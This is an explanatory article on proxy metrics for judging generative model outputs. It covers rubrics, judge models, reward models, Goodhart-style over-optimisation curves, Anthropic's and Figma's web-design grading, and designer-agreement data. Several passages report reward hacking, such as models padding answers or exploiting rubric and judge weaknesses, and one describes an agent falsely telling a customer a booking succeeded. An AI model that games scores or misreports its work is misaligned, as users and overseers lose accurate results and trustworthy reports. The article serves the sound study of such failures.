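# Proxy metrics for subjective quality in generative model outputs

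## What it means to measure subjective quality

A proxy metric is a measurable score that stands in for a quality people care about but cannot measure directly. Developers of generative models (systems that produce text, images, web pages or interfaces) rely on proxy metrics when the quality they want is partly a matter of taste. They use the scores to compare versions of a model, to pick the best of several outputs, and to guide post-training, the stages after initial training that shape a model's behaviour. A metric's flaws matter most in post-training, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not a person would call the result better.

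Suppose a bar owner asks an image model for a poster: jazz night, Friday at nine, free entry. A program can check the spelling by reading the words off the image and comparing them with the request, and anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same answer. No such procedure can determine whether the poster is good. There is no correct poster to compare it with, and two designers can disagree about it without either being wrong. Its quality also depends on who will see it and on how its parts work together, since a crooked hand-drawn typeface may improve one layout and ruin another. Developers therefore ask other questions that do have definite answers, and hope those answers correlate with quality.

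### Five kinds of proxy

The simplest substitute is a rule-based check, which is ordinary code. Chrome for Developers' *Design your evaluations*, a guide for people who build applications on language models, describes an app that writes a company's motto and picks its colour palette. Code checks that the motto has no more than six words, that every colour is a valid colour code, and that the contrast ratio between text and background is at least 4.5 to 1. On the jazz poster, a check like this would catch pale yellow lettering on white. It would also pass a white rectangle with the right words in black Arial, because it tests only the property that someone coded, not whether the whole poster is worth looking at.

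A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader checks an output against one by one. The Chrome guide recommends one for the palette because there is no perfect palette to compare with. Its sample criteria include whether the colours suit the product and whether they clash with key words such as "organic". Anthropic's written criteria for web design are also a rubric. To get a single number, developers usually give each criterion a weight, mark it yes or no, and divide the weight earned by the total weight. Suppose the poster rubric gives 3 points for a legible date, 2 for a mood that suggests jazz, 2 for a clear focal point and 1 for having no clip art. A poster that meets every criterion except the focal point scores (3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75.

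A rubric measures only the qualities its writers thought to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions by training a language model on medical and science questions with rubric scores as the reward. Even when an accurate grader applied the rubric, judges given the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges without it rated the original higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. Rubrics ought to be easier to write for medicine and science than for posters.

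The grader in such a set-up is usually a judge model, a language or vision-language model that developers prompt to grade or compare outputs. A judge model can respond to the look of the entire poster, which code cannot, but it has its own biases, and people may not share its verdict. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, reports that judge models favour outputs for their position in the prompt, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own writing, and that some have rewarded answers made up only of punctuation. Training against a judge can reinforce outputs that exploit these weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the criteria that the judge newly credited the model with meeting. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65%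 by the end.

Reward models take their standard of quality from preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a person preferred, and learn to predict the choice. This lets them pick up patterns that raters could never have put into a rubric, but they cannot separate the reason for a choice from features that happened to accompany it. Length is the best-known example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how raters who struggle to judge a complex answer tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this association, and the model trained against it then pads its answers with repetition and formatting.

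The fifth kind is user behaviour: clicks, downloads, return visits, or the thumbs-up that OpenAI turned into a training reward for ChatGPT. It records what people do when they want the output for their own use, which paid raters can't provide. It doesn't show why they clicked, what the majority who gave no feedback thought, or whether the output served its purpose, such as bringing people to the jazz night. Users probably also share a bias that Wang and colleagues describe in paid raters, who tend to favour answers that agree with them.

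In practice the kinds mix. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), reward models fitted to pairwise choices remain the default in language-model training, but the developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced them by having the model in training judge its own outputs against a rubric.

### From choices to scores

Most people find it easier to say which of two posters they prefer than to give one poster a mark out of ten. Training needs a number for each output, though, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item *i* a single strength *b_i* and sets the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* at

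P(i beats j) = exp(b_i) / (exp(b_i) + exp(b_j))

If poster A has strength 1 and poster B has strength 0, the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Only the difference in strength matters, so strengths of 5 and 4 give the same result. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal strengths give 0.5.

Developers use the formula to find the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. For a fixed set of items, such as the models on a leaderboard, the result is a table with one strength per item. A reward model replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a request and an output and returns a strength, so it can score a poster that no rater has seen.

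The formula treats disagreement as noise and allows for a lot of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated 300,000 artificial choices this way and found that 33.6% of them differed from the choices a noiseless comparison would have produced. Noise is a fair description of why raters differ about spelling or facts, but a more doubtful one for taste. A 73% win rate may mean that everyone leans slightly towards poster A, or that 73 people in 100 would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B. The model assigns the same strengths in both cases. It also cannot represent a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More preference data will not fix either problem, because both come from reducing each item to a single number.

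### From a score to a training reward

Turning a score into a reward is mechanical. The model produces several posters for the same request, and the scorer gives each one a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the posters with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with a new request. The model's only feedback is the scores, with no explanation of what was wrong with the low-scoring posters.

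Developers usually add a leash. They subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out what the ideal solution to this trade-off looks like. Each output's new probability is proportional to

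old probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the weight on the penalty. A large λ keeps the model close to where it began. A small λ means aggressive optimisation: at λ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an output's odds against its rival by about 2.7, and at λ = 0.01 the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000.

A developer can apply similar pressure without training by drawing *n* outputs from the unchanged model and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*n* sampling, and much of the theory of over-optimisation starts from it because it is easy to analyse.

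### Where the score and the quality part

Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for a single output as its true quality minus its proxy reward. Nobody can compute this gap exactly, because true quality can't be measured directly, but human ratings give an estimate. *CogEvol* (2026), which presents a system that generates interactive learning pages, collected human ratings for 128 pages and put both the ratings and its automatic reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

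A gap of that size does little by itself to show whether a proxy is useful for ranking or training. If the proxy overrated every page by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged, and training would still push in the right direction. The gap does damage when it varies enough between outputs to reverse their order.

Gans gives a small example of such a reversal. A model can produce three outputs, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The outputs also have some spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and on that feature they score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy mixes the two, with a weight of 0.6 on true quality and 0.4 on the spurious feature:

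- first output: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- second output: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- third output: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

The worst of the three outputs has the highest score. If they were posters, the first might be well composed, the second dull but serviceable, and the third a neon saxophone so bright that the date is unreadable.

A developer could easily miss this, because the starting model produces the first two outputs 49% of the time each and the third only 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.88 across everything the model normally produces. Most people validating a metric would be happy with that. The table below shows what happens under optimisation. The first and last rows give Gans's two endpoints, and the rows between them come from putting other values of λ into his formula.

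| Optimisation | Good poster | Dull poster | Neon poster | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| λ = 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| λ close to 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy score rises in every row, so someone who watched only that column would see steady progress. True quality rises at first, because optimisation first removes the dull posters, but then falls well below its starting point as the neon poster takes over.

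This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The lower half of the table shows over-optimisation, where a proxy has been pushed so far that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. The example also shows that a good average correlation offers little protection, because it comes almost entirely from common outputs and optimisation moves the model away from those. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that results depend much more on the proxy's accuracy among the best outputs than on its overall accuracy.

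### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for this pattern. The three OpenAI researchers wanted to know how far one can optimise against a reward model before quality declines. Measuring that with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

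For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward followed

R(d) = d (a − b d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selecting for the proxy. The second is the cost, and it grows with the square of the distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, where it equals 1, and at d = 4 nothing is left of it.

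Distance converts to a number of samples through KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. A distance of 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples, and a distance of 4 to choosing the best of about 24 million, so with these constants the benefit appears within relatively few samples and takes far more to disappear. The researchers proposed their curve after seeing data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the training described above, they found a related curve, d (a − b log d).

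They also interpreted the two constants. Any proxy contains some random error, so selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. That makes the gain in quality smaller than the proxy score suggests, but under simple assumptions about the error it never makes quality fall. They attributed the fall mainly to optimisation pushing the model towards outputs that the reward model's training data did not cover. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher far past the point where length helps. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the curve in their experiments and only had the same effect as stopping early.

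These results come from GPT-3-era models, and the "true" reward was itself a model, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their set-up measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which may well be larger for taste.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of true quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n sampling, given some mild conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows. It can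 rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the more posters a developer samples, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one won because of an error in the score.

Two papers from 2026 extend the pattern to settings where a reward model does not serve as the ground truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy under best-of-n still rose and then fell on school mathematics, where answers can be checked directly. Subtracting a penalty from the reward model's uncertain scores removed the fall in that test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when rubric scores served as the reward and the test questions came from outside the training domain. It proposes grading each round on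 a random subset of the criteria, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them.

The understanding of how much preference data helps has changed most. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If this relationship is taken at face value, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly. They therefore recommend that the KL divergence a developer allows between the trained model and the starting model grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

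Their ground truth was still a model, and they leave human preferences to future work. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) come closest to measuring those preferences, in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories, and studied how the average human rating changes as the items that a proxy scores highly get more weight. For small distances they derived a gain of A d + B d², where *d* is again the square root of the KL divergence. When B is negative, this is the 2022 best-of-n curve. A and B, estimated from 30% of the rated items, predicted the gain on the rest better than A alone did. They tested only gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.10, whereas picking the better of two posters already gives about 0.19.

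## Grading generated web designs: written criteria at Anthropic, human scores at Figma

In late 2025, a language model asked for a landing page, with no instructions about its look, would probably have used the Inter typeface, a purple gradient on white and very little animation. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) attributes this to training data, because safe design choices dominate the web and a model samples from them unless told otherwise. Such a page would pass a rule-based check because nothing on it is broken, but it is dull, and people recognise it at once as the work of a model.

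Anthropic's first remedy was a prompt of about 400 tokens that listed habits to avoid and alternatives to try. It helped, but Prithvi Rajasekaran, who co-wrote it, found that prompting alone could improve the designs only so far. Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, described a second attempt in a March 2026 post for Anthropic. A judge model grades each page against four written criteria, and the generator revises the page in response. The proxy consists of the criteria, some scored examples and the judge model, and Rajasekaran did not train a reward model for it.

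### Four criteria instead of one question

The experiment began from the observation that "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently. Rajasekaran replaced it with "does this follow our principles for good design?" The principles are still opinions, so the new question is not really more objective than the old one. Its advantage is that a person settled the opinions beforehand, and the judge only has to compare a page with them. They took the form of four criteria:

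| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Claude's usual level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and imagery that combine into a distinct mood and identity | Often bland | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices, as opposed to templates, library defaults and AI habits such as purple gradients over white cards | Often bland | Higher |
| Craft | Type hierarchy, spacing, colour harmony, contrast | Good | Lower |
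| Functionality | Users can understand the page, find the main actions and finish tasks without guessing | Good | Lower |

The post gives no figures for the weights, but it explains them. Claude, Anthropic's model, already did well on craft and functionality. If nearly every page scores high on a criterion, that criterion can't separate interesting pages from dull ones.

Changing the weights can change which page wins. In an invented example, a safe page scores 5 for design quality, 4 for originality and 9 for each of the other two criteria, while a bolder page scores 7, 7, 6 and 6. With equal weights, the safe page wins by 6.75 to 6.5. If design quality and originality count double, the bolder page wins by 6.67 to 6.0, despite its worse spacing and more confusing buttons. Whoever chooses the weights decides how much of this to accept in exchange for a more distinctive design.

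Written criteria make graders more consistent. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to compare pairs of generated web pages. The experts gave the same verdict (first page better, second page better, or a tie) on 65% of pairs without criteria and 92% with a tree of yes-or-no tests written for each request. Most of the improvement involved ties. With ties excluded, the experts agreed 91% of the time even without criteria.

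Two people who share a checklist may also agree only because they are applying the same checklist. When the experts worked without one, their verdicts matched the original users' votes on only 53% of pairs. More agreement between experts would not necessarily raise that figure.

Judge models also benefit from a rubric. In *WebVR* (2026), a test in which models recreate a web page from a video, judges without a rubric gave inflated scores that bunched together. They agreed with interface experts 59% to 67% of the time, depending on whether they saw the code, a video of the result or both. With a rubric, agreement rose to 77% to 87%. In this test, the page in the video provides a reference for writing the rubric.

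Requests such as "build me a portfolio site" have no reference design to compare the result with. For such requests, *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that gives one overall score with a judge that scores four qualities separately and averages them. On 200 pairs of pages where a person had picked a favourite, the single score matched the person's choice in 48.5% of pairs and the four-part score in 69.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer draws, which fell from 28.5% to 8.5%, while wrong picks barely changed, from 23% to 22%.

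### The generator and the judge

In each run, a generator writes a page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript from a user's request. A separate judge model opens the page through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser. It clicks around, takes screenshots, scores the four criteria and writes a detailed critique. The generator reads the critique, then refines the current design if the scores are going well or abandons it for a different look. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds per page. A full run could take up to four hours because the judge used each page instead of scoring a single screenshot.

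The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The resemblance is loose because neither model in Rajasekaran's loop is trained, and the generator changes its designs only in response to the written critique.

Rajasekaran gave the grading to a separate judge, either another model or a second copy of the same one, because agents asked to evaluate their own work praised it confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem was worst for design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong. A separate judge is still lenient, because it is also a language model and tends to grade model-written work generously. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output. One likely reason is that the generator has its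 own plans and justifications in its context when it grades, while the judge starts with the page.

Rajasekaran calibrated the judge with a few example designs, each with a detailed score breakdown. The examples were meant to align the judge's scores with Rajasekaran's own preferences and reduce drift between rounds. If a 7 meant something different in the twelfth round than in the second, the generator might abandon a design that was improving or keep polishing one that was not.

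Examples were not always enough. When Rajasekaran later extended the loop to complete applications, the judge would identify a real problem, then reason that it was minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The fix was to read the judge's logs, find where its verdicts differed from Rajasekaran's, and edit the prompt. Rajasekaran repeated this by hand several times before the grading looked reasonable.

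### What the rounds added

The first page of each run, generated before the judge had given any feedback, was already noticeably better than what Claude produced with no prompting, because Rajasekaran had put the four criteria in the generator's prompt as well as the judge's. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving the model the criteria, which takes one prompt, and some came from the rounds of critique, which took hours. The post doesn't separate the two effects.

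After that, scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, with room for improvement left. Sansford and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a similar loop and published the numbers. In theirs, one model critiques a screenshot, a second turns the critique into advice about the code, and a third rewrites the page. They tried it on 600 requests that real users had made on WebDev Arena, a site where people compare generated web pages. A judge model scored every version from 1 to 10:

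| Generator | First page | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

The first round produced between 63% and 81% of the three-round gain. The third round raised Sonnet's score by 0.03 points, and by then the process had used about 20 times as many tokens as the first page alone. The critique itself seems to matter, since asking the smallest model to improve its page without feedback raised its score by only 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round with a critic. However, a model assigned all of these scores, and no people compared the pages.

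The last column gives the score of each page's highest-scoring version. The same judge picks that version and scores it, so some versions will have won because the judge overrated them, which is the winner's curse again. The best version's true advantage over the final one is probably smaller than the table shows.

It may still be real, because Rajasekaran noticed something similar by eye. Later versions tended to be better overall, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle round to the final one. If the judge had also scored the middle version higher, the later rounds had made the design worse, and keeping the top-scoring version would fix the problem. If the judge had scored the final version higher, the loop had started to raise the score while making the design worse, which is over-optimisation on a small scale and needs a different remedy. The post doesn't give the judge's scores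 for the versions Rajasekaran liked best.

Complexity did grow over the rounds, as the generator responded to each critique with a more ambitious design. Sansford and colleagues saw a possible downside of this in their smallest model, whose score for looks rose by 10.4% over three rounds while its score for code quality fell by 3.2%. They had told the critic to put visual problems first, and code quality did not fall with the two Claude models, so perhaps only weak generators get worse at what the critic doesn't mention.

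### Wording that became a style

The criteria also influenced the designs in a way Rajasekaran had not fully expected. They included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and the pages began to converge on a particular look. This is a mild case of diversity collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few similar, high-scoring ones. The generator had the criteria in its prompt and apparently treated the phrase partly as a description of what to make, whereas a person would read it as a remark about standards.

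The same problem had arisen with the 2025 prompt. It told Claude to avoid overused typefaces such as Inter and Arial, but Claude often used Space Grotesk instead, so the prompt also included a warning about Space Grotesk. A separate typeface prompt in the same post recommends Space Grotesk by name. Later, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 described a new house style with cream backgrounds, serif headlines and a terracotta accent. Nothing shows that the grading criteria caused it. But a judge that checks originality by looking for purple gradients would not penalize a hundred cream and terracotta pages. Each page might look original by itself, and a judge that sees one page at a time cannot detect that they are all alike.

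The loop could also produce unexpected designs. Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum, and by the ninth round had a polished dark landing page, much as expected. In the tenth round, the generator discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways between galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen a leap like that from a model working in a single pass. The post describes no other design run in detail and presents this one as a notable example, so it is little evidence of how often such leaps occur.

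Rajasekaran published no table of scores for the design runs and didn't say how many runs there were. Nobody compared the pages blind. The person who wrote the criteria and calibrated the judge also decided whether the results were good, knowing which round each page came from. A fairly easy test would resolve much of the uncertainty. A few designers who had no part in the project could pick the best version from a shuffled set with the scores removed.

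Developers can also try to train the loop's benefits into a model so that they don't have to run every round each time. Sansford and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest generator on the best-scoring pages from the loop. It gained 4.4% in a single pass, about a quarter of the best version's gain, with almost no extra tokens. This kind of training also teaches the model the judge's preferences, including any mistaken ones. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) goes further and trains one model to generate, critique and refine. Its reward for pages comes from running them in a browser, so it measures whether they work but not taste.

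### How often judges pass failed work

Rajasekaran's account of a lenient judge is anecdotal. Measuring leniency requires cases with known correct answers, and design has few. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses customer service instead. In its main test, an AI agent handles simulated airline and retail customers, and a program checks the final state of the database to see whether the agent did what the customer needed. A judge model reads the transcript and predicts the result without seeing the database.

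A judge with a generic hand-written rubric passed 9 of 52 failed runs (17%). In one of them, the booking system replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed the run with high confidence because the agent's closing message sounded confident.

The researchers then tried to improve the rubric automatically with a method called RubricForge. It collects the runs that the judge got wrong, shows them to a model with the true outcomes, and asks it to revise the rubric. It keeps a revision only if it does at least as well as the best rubric so far on a separate set of runs. This is close to what Rajasekaran did by hand with the judge's logs, except that the corrections come from a database rather than one person's opinion.

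With the new rubric, the same judge passed 6 of the 52 failures, three fewer than with the generic one. That is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as "roughly half as often". If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric about a quarter of the time, and the paper's significance test on overall agreement gave the same result (p = 0.248). On a second test, with a simulated online shop, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the generic rubric and 22 with the new one. The improvement is therefore doubtful. The judge's leniency with the generic rubric is much better established, since it passed about a sixth of the failures in one test and half in the other.

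Another result in the study is relevant to Rajasekaran's calibration method. Adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric increased the number of failures the judge passed from 9 to 17 out of 52. The two cases differ a lot. The study's judge was a small 7-billion-parameter model that was also used as the agent, and its examples were whole transcripts with known outcomes, while Rajasekaran's had a score for every criterion. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that examples make a judge stricter without testing it on known failures.

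Models that grade web pages also tend to pass features that don't work. Li and colleagues built a set of 502 checks for whether particular features of a page worked. When GPT-4.1 read the code, 28% of the features it passed did not work. UI-TARS-1.5, a model that operates a page as a user would, cut that to 18%, but it also rejected 30% of the features that did work, partly because it sometimes failed to carry out the steps itself. Each model judged about 75% of the features correctly.

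Judges could also be too literal. One request was for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", but the stars on the page were labelled "Presentation". The human grader accepted the page, but both kinds of judge rejected it.

These results give some support to Rajasekaran's decision to have the judge open each page, at least for catching things that don't work, but less to the idea that this helps it judge overall quality. A set-up that operated the pages matched the experts' preferences 60.6% of the time, while GPT-4.1 matched them 60.9% of the time using the code and a screenshot, scoring one page at a time. Given both pages together, GPT-4.1 reached 70.3%, against 84.6% for a human. Rajasekaran's judge graded one page at a time, the harder method. All the models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

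A judge also can't grade qualities it can't perceive. In one of Rajasekaran's later runs, the loop took about four hours and $124 to build a music production program. The judge found that users couldn't drag audio clips and that the record button captured no sound. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback was less useful for judging whether the music was good.

### Figma Make and its human graders

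Figma, which makes design software, had faced the grading problem about a year earlier and relied mainly on people. Figma Make, launched in May 2025, turns a written request or an existing design into a working prototype. Figma's earlier Make Designs tool assembled screens from approved components, but Make has a model write code, so its results can vary far more. David Kossnick, who led AI products at Figma, described the company's evaluations in First Round Review's *The Art of Evals* (2025).

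Graders gave each result two scores from 1 to 4. The design score covered how the result looked and whether the grader would use it. The functionality score covered whether it worked, even if it looked rough. The design score mostly measures accuracy when the user supplies a mock-up, because the grader can compare the result with it. If the user supplies only a sentence, the grader has to rely on taste.

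Figma kept the two scores separate because its users wanted different things. In Creator Economy's *Figma's AI Prototyping Tool is Here And...It's a Must Try*, Kossnick gives the example of people building internal tools, who may care more about whether a prototype works than how it looks. With a single weighted total, like the one in the invented example above, Figma would have had to decide in advance which users to favor.

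The team found this out by letting people use a rough version. About 30 people on the AI team went first, posting their request, a link to the result and the two scores in Slack. Within a day the team had hundreds of examples. Product managers and designers, who most resembled the intended customers, went next and put about 1,000 examples on a shared whiteboard. Kossnick called that probably the most helpful day of the project. The team then invited the entire company to in-person sessions (15 according to one interview, 12 according to the other). An employee in the people department built a game for learning colleagues' names and faces, which a team of designers would not have thought to test. Outside customers came last and gave feedback through buttons in the product.

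The best results and most frustrating failures from the company sessions became a fixed set of more than 1,000 evaluation items. Every night, contractors graded what different versions of Make produced from the set. The versions used different system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) or different models, such as one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The next morning, the team could see which requests had produced better results and which had produced worse ones. The team also sorted the requests by type, such as games and internal tools, and by whether they began from a mock-up or from text.

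When the requests stay fixed, a change in the average comes from the product and not from a different mix of requests. Fixed requests also make it possible to detect small changes with a coarse scale. If the score for a single request typically moves about one point up or down between versions for reasons unrelated to quality, those movements largely cancel over 1,000 requests. The average is then uncertain by only about 1/√1000, or 0.03 points, so a shift of 0.1 points would stand out.

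Averaging scores doesn't correct errors that all the graders share. The contractors worked from a written guide with examples of good and bad results. Kossnick compares the guide to the handbook that Google gives the people who rate its search results. If the guide gives too much weight to a certain kind of layout, every contractor will overrate that layout every night.

A fixed set of requests can also go out of date. Kossnick warns that a team can spend a long time improving its scores on the set, then find that its users' requests are 30% different. In that case, he says, the team has been optimising for the wrong thing and needs to start over.

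People graded only what required human judgement. Scripts checked questions with a definite answer, such as whether the code compiled. Judge models graded some well-defined tasks using a prompt with guidelines and examples, and staff checked the results and adjusted the prompt. Kossnick thought that teaching a model to copy human judgement was reasonably doable for some tasks and impossible for others. After launch, A/B tests, which give each half of the users a different version, showed how each version affected what people did.

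Figma also ran a randomised trial of Make with 50 designers and 50 product managers, according to the design firm ZURB. Design work went 20% faster with Make, and participants found it 16% easier. Neither result measures whether the designs were better.

### Whose taste the scores encode

At Anthropic, one engineer, Rajasekaran, calibrated the judge to personal preference, and was open about this and accepted that tastes vary. If the designs did improve, that shows a loop can move Claude towards what one person likes, but not whether other people would like the results, which probably matters more for a company with millions of users.

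Figma drew on many more people, but most of them worked at a design-software company, and Figma brought in outside customers only after making the main decisions about direction. Somebody at Figma also had to turn all those reactions into a guide, which the contractors then had to apply consistently, regardless of their own taste. A contractor with a guide therefore does much the same work as a judge model with four criteria, and whoever wrote the guide or the criteria made the important choices.

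The methods differ largely because the teams needed judgments at different frequencies. Rajasekaran needed one every round, up to 15 times in a run of a few hours, which was too often for a panel of people to reasonably keep up. Figma needed to know whether each night's version was better than the previous night's, and could wait until morning for the answer.

Graders' errors also have fairly little chance to add up when a team picks among a few versions a night. A generator that rewrites the same page 15 times for the same judge has many more chances to produce something that the judge overrates.

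Nearly all of the Figma evidence comes from interviews that Kossnick gave around the launch. The interviews describe a process but contain no scores, so they can't show that the nightly grades rose or that customers agreed with the grades. Neither company's account includes a figure for how often two graders, working independently, gave the same page the same score. Designers disagree often enough that high agreement can't be assumed.

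## Do designers agree, and can automatic scorers match them?

TASTE, a dataset released in May 2026, records how often professional designers agree about generated graphic design. Ten designers recruited through Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, were split into two groups of five. For each prompt, four text-to-image models each made one image, such as a logo, poster or flyer. Without knowing which model had made which image, the designers chose the better image in each of the six possible pairs, judging one criterion at a time.

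One group judged the look of the images by overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other group judged how well the images followed a detailed description, by colour accuracy, spatial accuracy, text accuracy and overall preference. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, which gave 480 pairs per criterion and 4,320 in all. Each pair received five votes.

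### How to measure agreement

Suppose two designers rank four jazz posters. One ranks them A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. They agree on four of the six pairs and disagree about A against B and C against D. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total:

tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs on which the two designers agree, which is 67% here.

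Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and for both scores and choices. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. When raters choose between two equally popular options, they would disagree half the time by chance. The two designers above disagree on a third of the pairs, so their alpha is 1 − 0.333 / 0.5, or 0.33, ignoring a small correction for sample size. Tau and alpha are therefore on nearly the same scale for choices between two images, so studies that report either can be compared, but this does not hold for ratings out of five.

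Neither statistic shows what kind of disagreement there is. If three designers rank three posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each designer is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no favourite. Frequent cycles would suggest that designers hold several incompatible sets of preferences, while rare cycles would make it more likely that they share a rough order, with individual differences. For comparison, the majority preferences from five random rankings of four images contain at least one cycle about 21% of the time.

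### Moderate agreement, and more of it about accuracy

TASTE compares its designers with people in three older datasets, who ranked kinds of sushi, rated films or ranked generated images. It repeatedly draws five people and four items from each, so that every figure describes panels of the same size. The last column below converts tau into a percentage.

| What people ranked | Average tau | Two people agree on |
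|---|---|---|
| Generated images, mostly photo-style | 0.302 | 65% of pairs |
| *TASTE: accuracy of the text* | 0.224 | 61% |
| Films | 0.216 | 61% |
| *TASTE: spatial accuracy* | 0.182 | 59% |
| *TASTE: overall preference (both groups)* | 0.159 and 0.163 | 58% |
| *TASTE: mood and tone* | 0.147 | 57% |
| *TASTE: colour accuracy* | 0.144 | 57% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 57% |
| *TASTE: visual hierarchy* | 0.128 | 56% |
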